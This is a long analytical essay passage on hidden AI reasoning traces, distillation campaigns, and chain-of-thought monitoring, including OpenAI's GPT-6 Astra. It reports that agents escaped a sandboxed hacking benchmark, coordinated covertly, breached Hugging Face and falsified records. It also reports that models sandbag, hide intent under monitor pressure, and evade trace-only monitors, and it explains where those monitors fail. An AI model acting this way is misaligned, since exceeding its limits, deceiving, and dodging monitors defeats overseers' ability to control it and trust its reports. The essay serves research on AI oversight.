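Legitimate vendors object that bans on obfuscation leave their code exposed to copying. In a Mozilla forum discussion titled *We will no longer accept extensions that contain obfuscated code*, the developer of a paid add-on feared losing five years of work and about $60,000 of investment to people who would copy the code and distribute a cracked version. The developer accepted that a determined person could undo the obfuscation, but compared it to a front-door lock, which is worth having even though a burglar can force it. Someone suggested in reply that Mozilla allow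 obfuscation for developers it had vetted.

The comparison to a lock is reasonable, but obfuscation has become easier to undo. The developer estimated that a person would need days or weeks to understand 5,000 lines of obfuscated code. CASCADE restores the hidden text in a typical file in seconds, and Jiang and colleagues have published its prompts and compiler framework, which a competitor can also use. Heavier obfuscation would protect the vendor better, but it would also make more work for reviewers.

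Private source submission could avoid this trade-off, at least for the store. In *Readable code for Review, but obfuscated for users*, Ilia P (2023) suggested that Google review an extension's readable code and obfuscate it before publication. Google would know what it had approved, and competitors would receive only the obfuscated version. Another developer replied that obfuscation slows programs and that people can reverse it. These are fair objections to obfuscation, but they do not show that the proposal would make Google's review less safe.

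Mozilla's current rule keeps the submitted source private. The add-on that users receive may be minified but not obfuscated. Mozilla could in principle allow obfuscation and verify it in the same way, by repeating the process and comparing the results. The developer would need an open-source obfuscator that produced the same output every time, but many obfuscators make random choices.

The proposal would not help reviewers outside the store. An antivirus company, or an employer deciding whether to allow an extension on its computers, would still have only the obfuscated version and would have to trust the store's judgement. Outsiders also help the store find suspicious extensions. Users had reported over 100 to Microsoft in 2025 by June, and obfuscation would make it harder for them to investigate an extension before reporting it. Such reports can be wrong, as the Material Theme case showed,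 although a private copy of the source might have let Microsoft discover that mistake before it removed the theme.

Even with the source code, a reviewer may not be able to tell what the author intended. A backup program and a data thief may both copy a user's files to a remote server. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compares 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless JavaScript packages, and traces their main weaknesses to this ambiguity. The best tool had an F1 score of 95.98%. F1 is high only when a tool catches most of the malware and most of its alarms are correct. The study also found that malware in this collection had come to resemble ordinary code, because attackers no longer needed obfuscation where nobody was scanning. A ban on obfuscation would not stop such malware.

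AI reviewers are also better at judging whether software is malicious than at explaining why. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), models averaged an F1 score of 0.91 with the best settings when they only had to decide whether a package was malicious, but 0.52 when they had to identify the specific signs. They also tended to raise false alarms. If such a system wrongly flags a developer's package, its explanation of what to fix may therefore be poor, even if the developer has handed over the source code.

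A vendor can instead keep a particularly valuable calculation on a server. Google allows extensions to send data to a server for processing, as long as the extension's own logic stays in the package. But this hides the server's code from reviewers as well as competitors. Reviewers can check what data the extension sends, but not what the vendor does with it.

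## Reasoning traces withheld by their developers

AI developers already keep their models on servers, so customers can send requests to a model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude and get answers, but they never receive the model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold part of what their models write. A model often reasons at length before it answers, and customers get a summary of this chain of thought, an encrypted copy, or both, instead of the original text.

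### Summaries and encrypted blocks

Companies connect their own programs to these models through an API, a set of commands that one program can send to another over the internet. According to OpenAI's current API guide, the models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden reasoning tokens per answer. OpenAI reports the exact number and charges for every token, but the API never returns the text. Customers can ask for a summary, although for the newest models they may first have to verify their organisation with OpenAI.

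The guide includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. It describes identifying Paris as the answer, considering a hint of the city's charm, and deciding to be direct. The summary is in the first person, so a reader could easily mistake it for the reasoning itself.

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the same feature, a separate model summarises Claude's reasoning, and no setting returns the raw text. With newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, customers get a summary only if they ask for one. Google had similar rules in June 2026. According to its *Gemini thinking*, the API returns only the final answer by default, and a requested summary can still be empty, for instance if the model did little reasoning.

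The encrypted copy exists because an agent often has to stop in the middle of its reasoning and wait for information. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check a flight and book a taxi if it is delayed:

1. The model reasons about the request and asks the customer's program to look up the flight. Google sends the program this instruction along with an encrypted block that preserves the reasoning so far.
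2. The program finds that the flight is delayed. It sends this result to Google with the rest of the conversation, including the unchanged block.
3. The model picks up its earlier reasoning from the block and asks the program to book a taxi.

Google Cloud compares the block to a "save state". Anthropic's API works much the same way, as does OpenAI's when OpenAI isn't storing the conversation.

The customer's computer can therefore hold a full encrypted copy of the trace that the customer cannot read. Because the provider keeps the key, it can protect the trace much better than a vendor can protect a program it ships.

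The developer can still read the trace. Anthropic's server decrypts the block to recover Claude's original reasoning, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists automated monitoring of agents' reasoning among the company's safeguards. But OpenAI has agreed not to retain some customers' data. If it wanted to investigate one of these customers' agents weeks later, it would presumably still have the key but not the encrypted block. The customer might have kept the block but would be unable to decrypt it.

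Both companies also limit where a block works. OpenAI discards the reasoning if a customer moves the conversation to another model family, a less capable model or a different organisation, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic lets only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 use reasoning that either of them wrote.

Developers have not always withheld this much. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's guide *Extended thinking* shows that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. OpenAI loosened its policy slightly in February 2025, giving users fuller summaries but still not the raw text, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025).

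OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss is an exception. It gives full access to its reasoning, as a user notes in the developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. OpenAI could hardly have prevented this, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine can see everything it generates.

### The developers' reasons

OpenAI began hiding raw traces with its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the decision to factors including user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the traces.

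The post doesn't explain the competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. OpenAI's current guide supports this interpretation because it mentions distillation.

OpenAI wanted to monitor traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if the model writes its reasoning freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the traces to comply with its policies or to please users. But traces without this training may contain things that OpenAI would not want users to see, so it hid them all.

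OpenAI could have shown people the traces without training on their reactions. But a company whose model produced embarrassing reasoning in public would come under pressure to clean it up through training, which might teach the model to leave out what a monitor needs. This is a reasonable argument against showing every trace to everyone, but a weaker one against showing them to safety researchers, who would not want them cleaned up.

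Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a trace can also contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. For example, a model might recall how to make a poison while working out that it should refuse to explain how. For safety reasons, Anthropic's API sometimes returns parts of Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form.

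But dangerous content is a reason to hide only the passages that contain it. The main reason to withhold everything is to prevent distillation, because a rival might want to train a model even on a trace about an ordinary spreadsheet formula.

### Why traces help distillation

In distillation, a company collects outputs from a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker one, called the student, to produce similar text. One of the examples in Anthropic's guide asks for the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. The answer is 21. A student that trains only on questions and answers like this one has to work out for itself how the three numbers are related. The working makes it plain:

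- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Each line of the trace divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder, and the last nonzero remainder is the greatest common divisor. A student model that learns to write such lines can solve the problem for other pairs of numbers. On harder problems, a trace may also include failed attempts and the checks that exposed them, which a final answer usually omits. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, calls traces a "prime target" because they reflect how a model reasons its way to an answer.

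The three lines of working above come from Anthropic's sample summary, not from a raw trace. A summary detailed enough for a customer to check the working can also be used to train a rival's model. A developer could make its summaries vaguer to prevent this, but they would be less useful to customers.

### Whether withholding prevents distillation

Large-scale distillation has continued even though developers withhold traces. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

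| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Attempts to obtain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial answers to political questions | Had Claude write out reasoning for finished answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and vision | Tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | None reported |

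MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Withholding Claude's reasoning does not protect the code it writes or the instructions it gives to customers' tools, because customers need to receive both.

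DeepSeek found a partial substitute for the withheld traces: explanations that Claude writes after the fact. These may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer, but a student model can still learn from them if the steps are sound. Anthropic regards such explanations as chain-of-thought training data. Anthropic did not report whether Moonshot's attempts to reconstruct the original traces succeeded.

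The efforts of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggest that Claude's reasoning was valuable to them and that withholding it hindered them. The extent is hard to judge because Anthropic did not publish how much any company's models improved or which Claude models each company used, and because Claude Sonnet 3.7 was still returning full traces in late 2025.

OpenAI has withheld the raw traces of its reasoning models since the first such model. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

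In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that DeepSeek had targeted reasoning abilities to train its R1 and V3 models. They listed extracting chains of thought among the more advanced tactics.

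If the agencies are right, withholding the traces did not stop these campaigns, though it may have slowed them, since the companies might have learned faster with access to every trace. The agencies' list does not isolate the effect of withholding because it covers models from several developers, whose policies on traces differed and changed over time.

Withholding reasoning traces cannot hide what a model's outputs reveal, and even a perfect obfuscator has the same limit. Distillation trains another model on those outputs. Encryption protects a trace the model has already written, but anyone with an account can ask the model for new answers and explanations.

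It is also unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic says that the companies it accused owe their rapid advances "in significant part" to abilities extracted from American models. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* notes that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations.

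Most of these parties have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Even the strongest claims about distillation, if true, would not show how much of the benefit came from reasoning traces rather than from ordinary answers and code.

According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios argued that as methods for detecting and limiting distillation improve, the abilities of distilled models may not hold up. That argument relies on defences other than hiding reasoning traces. Anthropic says it looks for coordinated accounts and for attempts to elicit reasoning, checks some customers' identities more strictly, and shares what it learns with other developers.

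Limits on volume could also help. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs it can train on. An outside overseer who wants to understand one agent's behaviour usually needs far fewer traces than these campaigns collected, so a cap would hinder that overseer less than a complete ban. However, the minimum number of traces a distiller needs is unclear.

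Edwards (2026), in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*, reports that the US advisory also suggests developers alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This could make harvested data less useful, but a developer that suspected the wrong customer would give an honest user altered answers, possibly without the user knowing.

### What customers and researchers lose

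An agent's owner often can't find out why the agent did something. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching the saved logs of Anthropic's coding agent for the model's reasoning in June 2026 and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no text. If such an agent deletes the wrong folder, its owner can see which command it ran, but not whether it misread an instruction, guessed, or knew that the folder mattered and deleted it anyway.

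Willison, who builds software with language models, made a similar complaint in 2024, calling it "a big step backwards" to hide such details. Some customers don't mind. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer always turned summaries off, while another wanted them so that users would trust the product.

The loss matters more to a company that wants to run its own monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be "far more effective" than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI can read its own models' reasoning, but its customers see only the actions, the outputs and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

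Developers offer substitutes for the raw text. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding it had disadvantages, and said it was training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. When OpenAI expanded its summaries in 2025, its researcher Noam Brown described them as "a big step closer" to the raw traces. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. Several of its newer models can also write short progress updates between actions for the person watching, but customers receive only a summary of these too.

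Such summaries probably work well enough for a customer who wants to follow an agent's progress or improve a prompt, but they are less reliable as evidence about misconduct. A short summary of 20,000 tokens of reasoning has to leave out nearly everything, and it could easily omit a sentence about deceiving the user. Another of the provider's models writes the summary, so a customer who doubts the provider's AI has to rely on a second model from the same provider.

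Customers can't measure what the summaries omit, because they can't check a summary against the encrypted block the way Mozilla checks an add-on against its source code. Sometimes they get no summary at all. The developer in the forum thread who requested summaries received them for only about half of GPT-5's answers.

Several of Anthropic's newer models may refuse when a user asks them to reveal their internal reasoning in an answer, and the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Refusing makes sense as a defence against what DeepSeek did, but an honest user who asks an agent to explain its actions could get the same refusal. Anthropic tells customers to read the summaries instead.

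Outside researchers have a related problem with the safety scores that developers publish. Davies and Bearman list four things worth measuring about a chain of thought:

- whether people can read it
- whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning
- how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses
- how much better a monitor does with the trace than without it

All four require the raw traces, so researchers without them cannot reproduce a developer's results. For example, Google DeepMind has said that the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than that of earlier models but still legible and informative. Outsiders without the traces cannot check either claim. Developers also use different tests, which makes their published scores hard to compare.

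Davies and Bearman think developers' worries about distillation and dangerous content are legitimate. They recommend giving raw traces to qualified outsiders rather than to the public, and a few developers have already done this on a small scale. Such access would help researchers check the published scores, but it would not help an ordinary customer find out why an agent deleted a folder.

The developers' best reply is that they read the traces themselves, so someone is monitoring them even if customers can't. This is an advantage over traces that nobody can interpret. But customers and the public must trust the company that built the model to look for problems and act on them, and the company has to keep its monitor running. Davies and Bearman describe a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as arguably the most significant publicly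 acknowledged case of AI agents acting without authorisation. OpenAI says its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running at the time.

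## Reasoning that monitors cannot read

A developer that withholds a reasoning trace can still read it, but its monitors benefit only if the text shows what the model is doing. The traces of OpenAI's agents showed this clearly when the agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The traces of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, show less of what the model is doing.

### The Hugging Face incident

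OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The agents were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet. Some agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, got online, and broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for ways to cheat.

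Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the attack while working on OpenAI's premises, with access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The traces show that agents knew they were out of bounds. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company with a leaked password token was "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution".

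Many agents also wanted to falsify the record of their actions because they believed an automated scorer would check it. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise describes the models as "highly explicit" in their traces about attempts to falsify records. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors see.

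OpenAI was not running trace monitoring on these tests. OpenAI says that this monitoring, in its current form, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July.

This is believable, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI is describing how a later system would have performed, and it had improved the monitors for its review using what it learned from the incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a July outage did not know how significant this was.

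### Why written reasoning helps

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next piece of text. Researchers call this limit the model's depth, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). To solve a problem that needs more steps, the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. An agent planning something complicated therefore usually has to put parts of the plan into text that a monitor can read.

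Reading an agent's reasoning trace is especially useful when its actions alone are ambiguous. Suppose a company asks an agent to test a safety system and the agent does a poor job. It may have made a mistake or failed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Its actions could be identical in both cases, but its trace might show which happened.

Models also write down things they could have worked out silently. A monitor can use these remarks too, but they are less dependable, because a model could stop making them and still finish the task.

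### The five conditions

Davies and Bearman recommend four measures of a trace, which belong to a chain of five conditions for monitoring. Developers should report something for each condition.

| Condition | An example of failure | What developers should report |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model does the work internally | Nothing public, but qualified outsiders get raw traces and details of the model's design |
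| People can read it | The model drifts into private shorthand | An average readability score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual reasoning | The model makes up reasons for an answer it has already chosen | Results from several kinds of test |
| A monitor can use it to catch harm | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
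| It adds to what actions reveal | Actions alone are just as informative | Results with actions only, the trace only, and both |

A failure early in the chain usually undermines the later conditions. If nobody can read a trace, for example, it hardly matters whether the trace is faithful. The last condition can also fail for a good reason, because monitors that watch only actions may improve until they no longer need the trace.

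Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 with five recommendations. All three companies fully met the recommendation to report how much reasoning traces improve monitoring, but only partly met the other four.

### Four kinds of failure

*Drifting language* is text that moves away from ordinary English, often into shorthand. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote "Need respect JAN hold", meaning that it should wait because another agent, JAN183411, had asked the group to hold off. A monitor that had seen the message board could work this out, but one with only the trace might not. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI printed plain-language translations beside its agents' reasoning when it described a different incident.

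*Encoded reasoning* is harder to notice. A trace might appear to be about repairing a web page while its wording also encodes the working for an unrelated maths problem. Researchers can test for this by rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording probably contained information that an ordinary reader would miss.

An *unfaithful explanation* is readable but contains the wrong reasons. In an OpenAI test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, researchers made a change to the prompt that shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers. The model's traces often contained a rationale that looked independent of the change, so a monitor would have had trouble detecting its influence.

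*Latent reasoning* never becomes text. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra answered a trivia question correctly while its trace, as instructed, described a sunlit desk and a mug. All language models do some work internally, and simple recall like this is not very worrying. It would be more worrying if models became able to plan something harmful in the same way. Researchers have built experimental models that reason mainly in internal numerical states, but according to Davies and Bearman, nobody has confirmed that a leading commercial model does so.

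A glossary or a better monitor might help with shorthand, but neither can recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

### Penalising bad thoughts

The best-known warning about damaging reasoning traces is OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, GPT-4o read another model's reasoning on programming tasks to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by getting a program to pass its tests without fixing it. GPT-4o caught this effectively even though it was weaker than the model it monitored.

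OpenAI describes also using the monitor in training, giving agents a lower reward whenever their traces triggered it, to find out whether suppressing "bad thoughts" would also suppress bad behaviour. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models under enough of this pressure learned to hide their intent and kept cheating substantially.

To see why this can happen, suppose an agent gets 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses 1 point if the monitor sees an intention to cheat. On a task it can't solve honestly, it scores 0 if it gives up, 0 if it cheats and says so, and 1 if it cheats without saying so. Training on this score therefore favors agents that keep quiet about cheating over agents that admit it or give up.

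OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model mainly to protect this rule and secondarily to prevent distillation.

The rule is hard to keep. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded traces while training some of its models. It concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly reassuring and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

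In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called for more research and investment in monitoring reasoning traces, alongside other safety methods, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that the opportunity to monitor traces might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. Its coauthors included Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, as Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* when Astra's results appeared.

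### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

A company that monitors millions of traces will often want a cheaper model to read them. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much small models could get from larger models' reasoning. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models working on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions.

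They showed a small model the first part of a trace and asked it to finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts. If A(x) is the small model's accuracy after seeing the first x% of the trace, their main score is

transfer utility = the average of A(x) over all the values of x tested

Suppose a small model gets 30% of the answers right after seeing a quarter of each trace, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it. The score is the average of these, 60%. A high score means the trace becomes useful early and stays useful. Measures that reward brevity can be misleading, since a trace that says only "the answer is 5" would do very well on them.

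GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, at 81%, but came 11th for transfer utility. The rankings are more mixed than Roytburg and colleagues' conclusion that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest. The overall correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, so stronger models tended to be harder for small ones to follow, but there were large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both 70% accurate, were among the four most accurate models but came first and third for transfer utility.

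Readable traces were often longer. Three models with high transfer utility, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, averaged about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per trace, while Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh, averaged 686. A developer who shortens traces to cut costs may therefore remove steps that a weaker monitor needs.

Transfer utility also helped predict whether weak monitors could check reasoning in maths and logic, but it was less useful for reasoning that depended on facts. The study left out the leading commercial models because their developers provide only summaries of the traces.

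### GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability

The most detailed public evidence about a leading model is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought compared with previous models.

In its standard tests, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to monitor Astra. Depending on the test, the monitor had to determine whether a hint had influenced an answer, which steps Astra had taken, or whether Astra had cheated. The monitor saw the trace, the actions, or both.

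OpenAI scored the monitor by multiplying the share of cheating it flagged by the share of honest work it cleared. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work would score 0.72. One that flags everything would score 0 because it clears no honest work.

When the monitor had access only to the trace, it scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most trace lengths. It also usually scored lower for Astra when it had access to everything. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter traces, some empty or nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed.

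The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but did not always close. On Patient Opinion and a test of destructive actions, Astra's longer traces were still less revealing than Sol's traces of similar length. In some impossible coding tasks, Astra described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI says this is not necessarily evidence of deliberate hiding.

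Astra's actions, however, were easier to monitor than Sol's. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it was worse at concealing the leak.

### Control over the trace and work done without one

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also measured abilities that could make Astra harder to monitor in future. One is a model's control over its own trace. A typical test gives the model a problem and tells it to reason in a particular form, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can follow these harmless instructions might also be able to keep incriminating remarks out of its trace.

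| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its trace, in OpenAI's test with traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its trace, in the institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it could solve half the time without a trace | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a trace-only monitor caught, when OpenAI told the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

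GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model, scored only 1.7% on OpenAI's test of control. Astra's control weakened as its reasoning got longer, so long traces are probably still more trustworthy than short ones.

The maths figures are the institute's estimates of each model's *time horizon*, which measures the difficulty of the problems it can solve by how long they take a person. Astra's was almost nine times as long as Sol's. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra could do far more without a reasoning trace than earlier models, including on tasks where it had nowhere else to write down its working. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn the reasoning off.

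The institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models. People could generally still understand it, but more of its phrases were unclear. Some of these would probably make sense with more context.

### Tests of whether Astra can evade monitors

OpenAI then pushed Astra to avoid detection. The trace-only monitor failed most clearly at catching sandbagging. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, it caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose, and on a set of programming tasks it caught no sandbagging.

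One layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also covers actions, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions. It did no better when OpenAI had not asked the models to avoid detection, so the failure was partly due to the monitor itself. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

Sabotage was much easier to catch. Monitors that specialised in the test and could see both the trace and the actions caught almost all of it, although Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's production system from raising its most urgent alert. In another test, Astra's traces became less revealing when it merely knew that a monitor was reading them, but a monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

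OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning. It gave Astra hard maths problems, which took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, to solve secretly while working on software. A monitor that saw everything detected the hidden maths every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can probably evade its monitors only on tasks it can do without written reasoning.

That is reassuring about complicated plots, but the set of tasks a model can do without written reasoning is growing quickly. A model needs little reasoning to sandbag on a multiple-choice test, and a company may rely on such a test to decide whether the model is safe to release.

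### OpenAI's reasons for releasing it

OpenAI released Astra because its tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

Some of the drop in misbehaviour could come from poorer visibility, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less. Tests that look at actions avoid this problem, and Astra did well on several of them. In one version of ExploitGym, OpenAI planted an off-limits system that offered an easier way to cheat. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of attempts at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did.

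The AI Security Institute ran simulations in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and the instructions did not specify whether agents could use it. Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that at the highest setting Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore weak evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

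OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released Astra even though its disclosure was bound to attract scrutiny, so the threat of bad publicity may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

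### The reported recurrent-depth design

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used a design called *recurrent depth*. A standard language model passes its data through a stack of layers once for each token it writes. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs some of those layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing each token.

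According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the report by November, although its staff came close to doing so. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) treats the design as fact. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers complained that the alarm was undue and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

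Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said that if the report was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI would be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on traces to work out what happened at Hugging Face. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

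Pachocki replied that monitoring might well get harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he also said that current leading models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Doubling the depth would add far less room for hidden reasoning than removing the reasoning trace would, because a trace of 1,000 tokens lets a model go through its layers 1,000 times in succession.

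In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter reasoning traces. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs fewer reasoning tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than its sibling model Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

This probably explains some of the shortening, but not all of OpenAI's results. Astra had much more control than Sol over traces of the same length, and on two tests it remained less revealing at matched lengths. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause the greater control, which grew during training and correlated with Astra's ability to work without a trace. Outsiders can't check this without details of the design. Davies and Bearman mention a proposal by Greenblatt and others that developers report a model's *opaque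 serial depth*, the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. Outsiders could use that figure to judge the risk whether or not a model uses loops.

### Why Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder

In an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki says OpenAI is steadily losing its ability to rely on traces. Models now mix reasoning with using tools and talking to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes them harder to separate from the reasoning it wants to leave unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

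The essay expresses hope that researchers can slow or reverse the decline, but argues that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Pachocki says that getting models to write more and monitoring their internal activations might strengthen oversight.

Other developers report some of the same problems, though Davies and Bearman's account suggests a milder decline. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. The company found that Claude Mythos 5.1, when given the most effective prompt, had slightly more control over its reasoning trace than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models.

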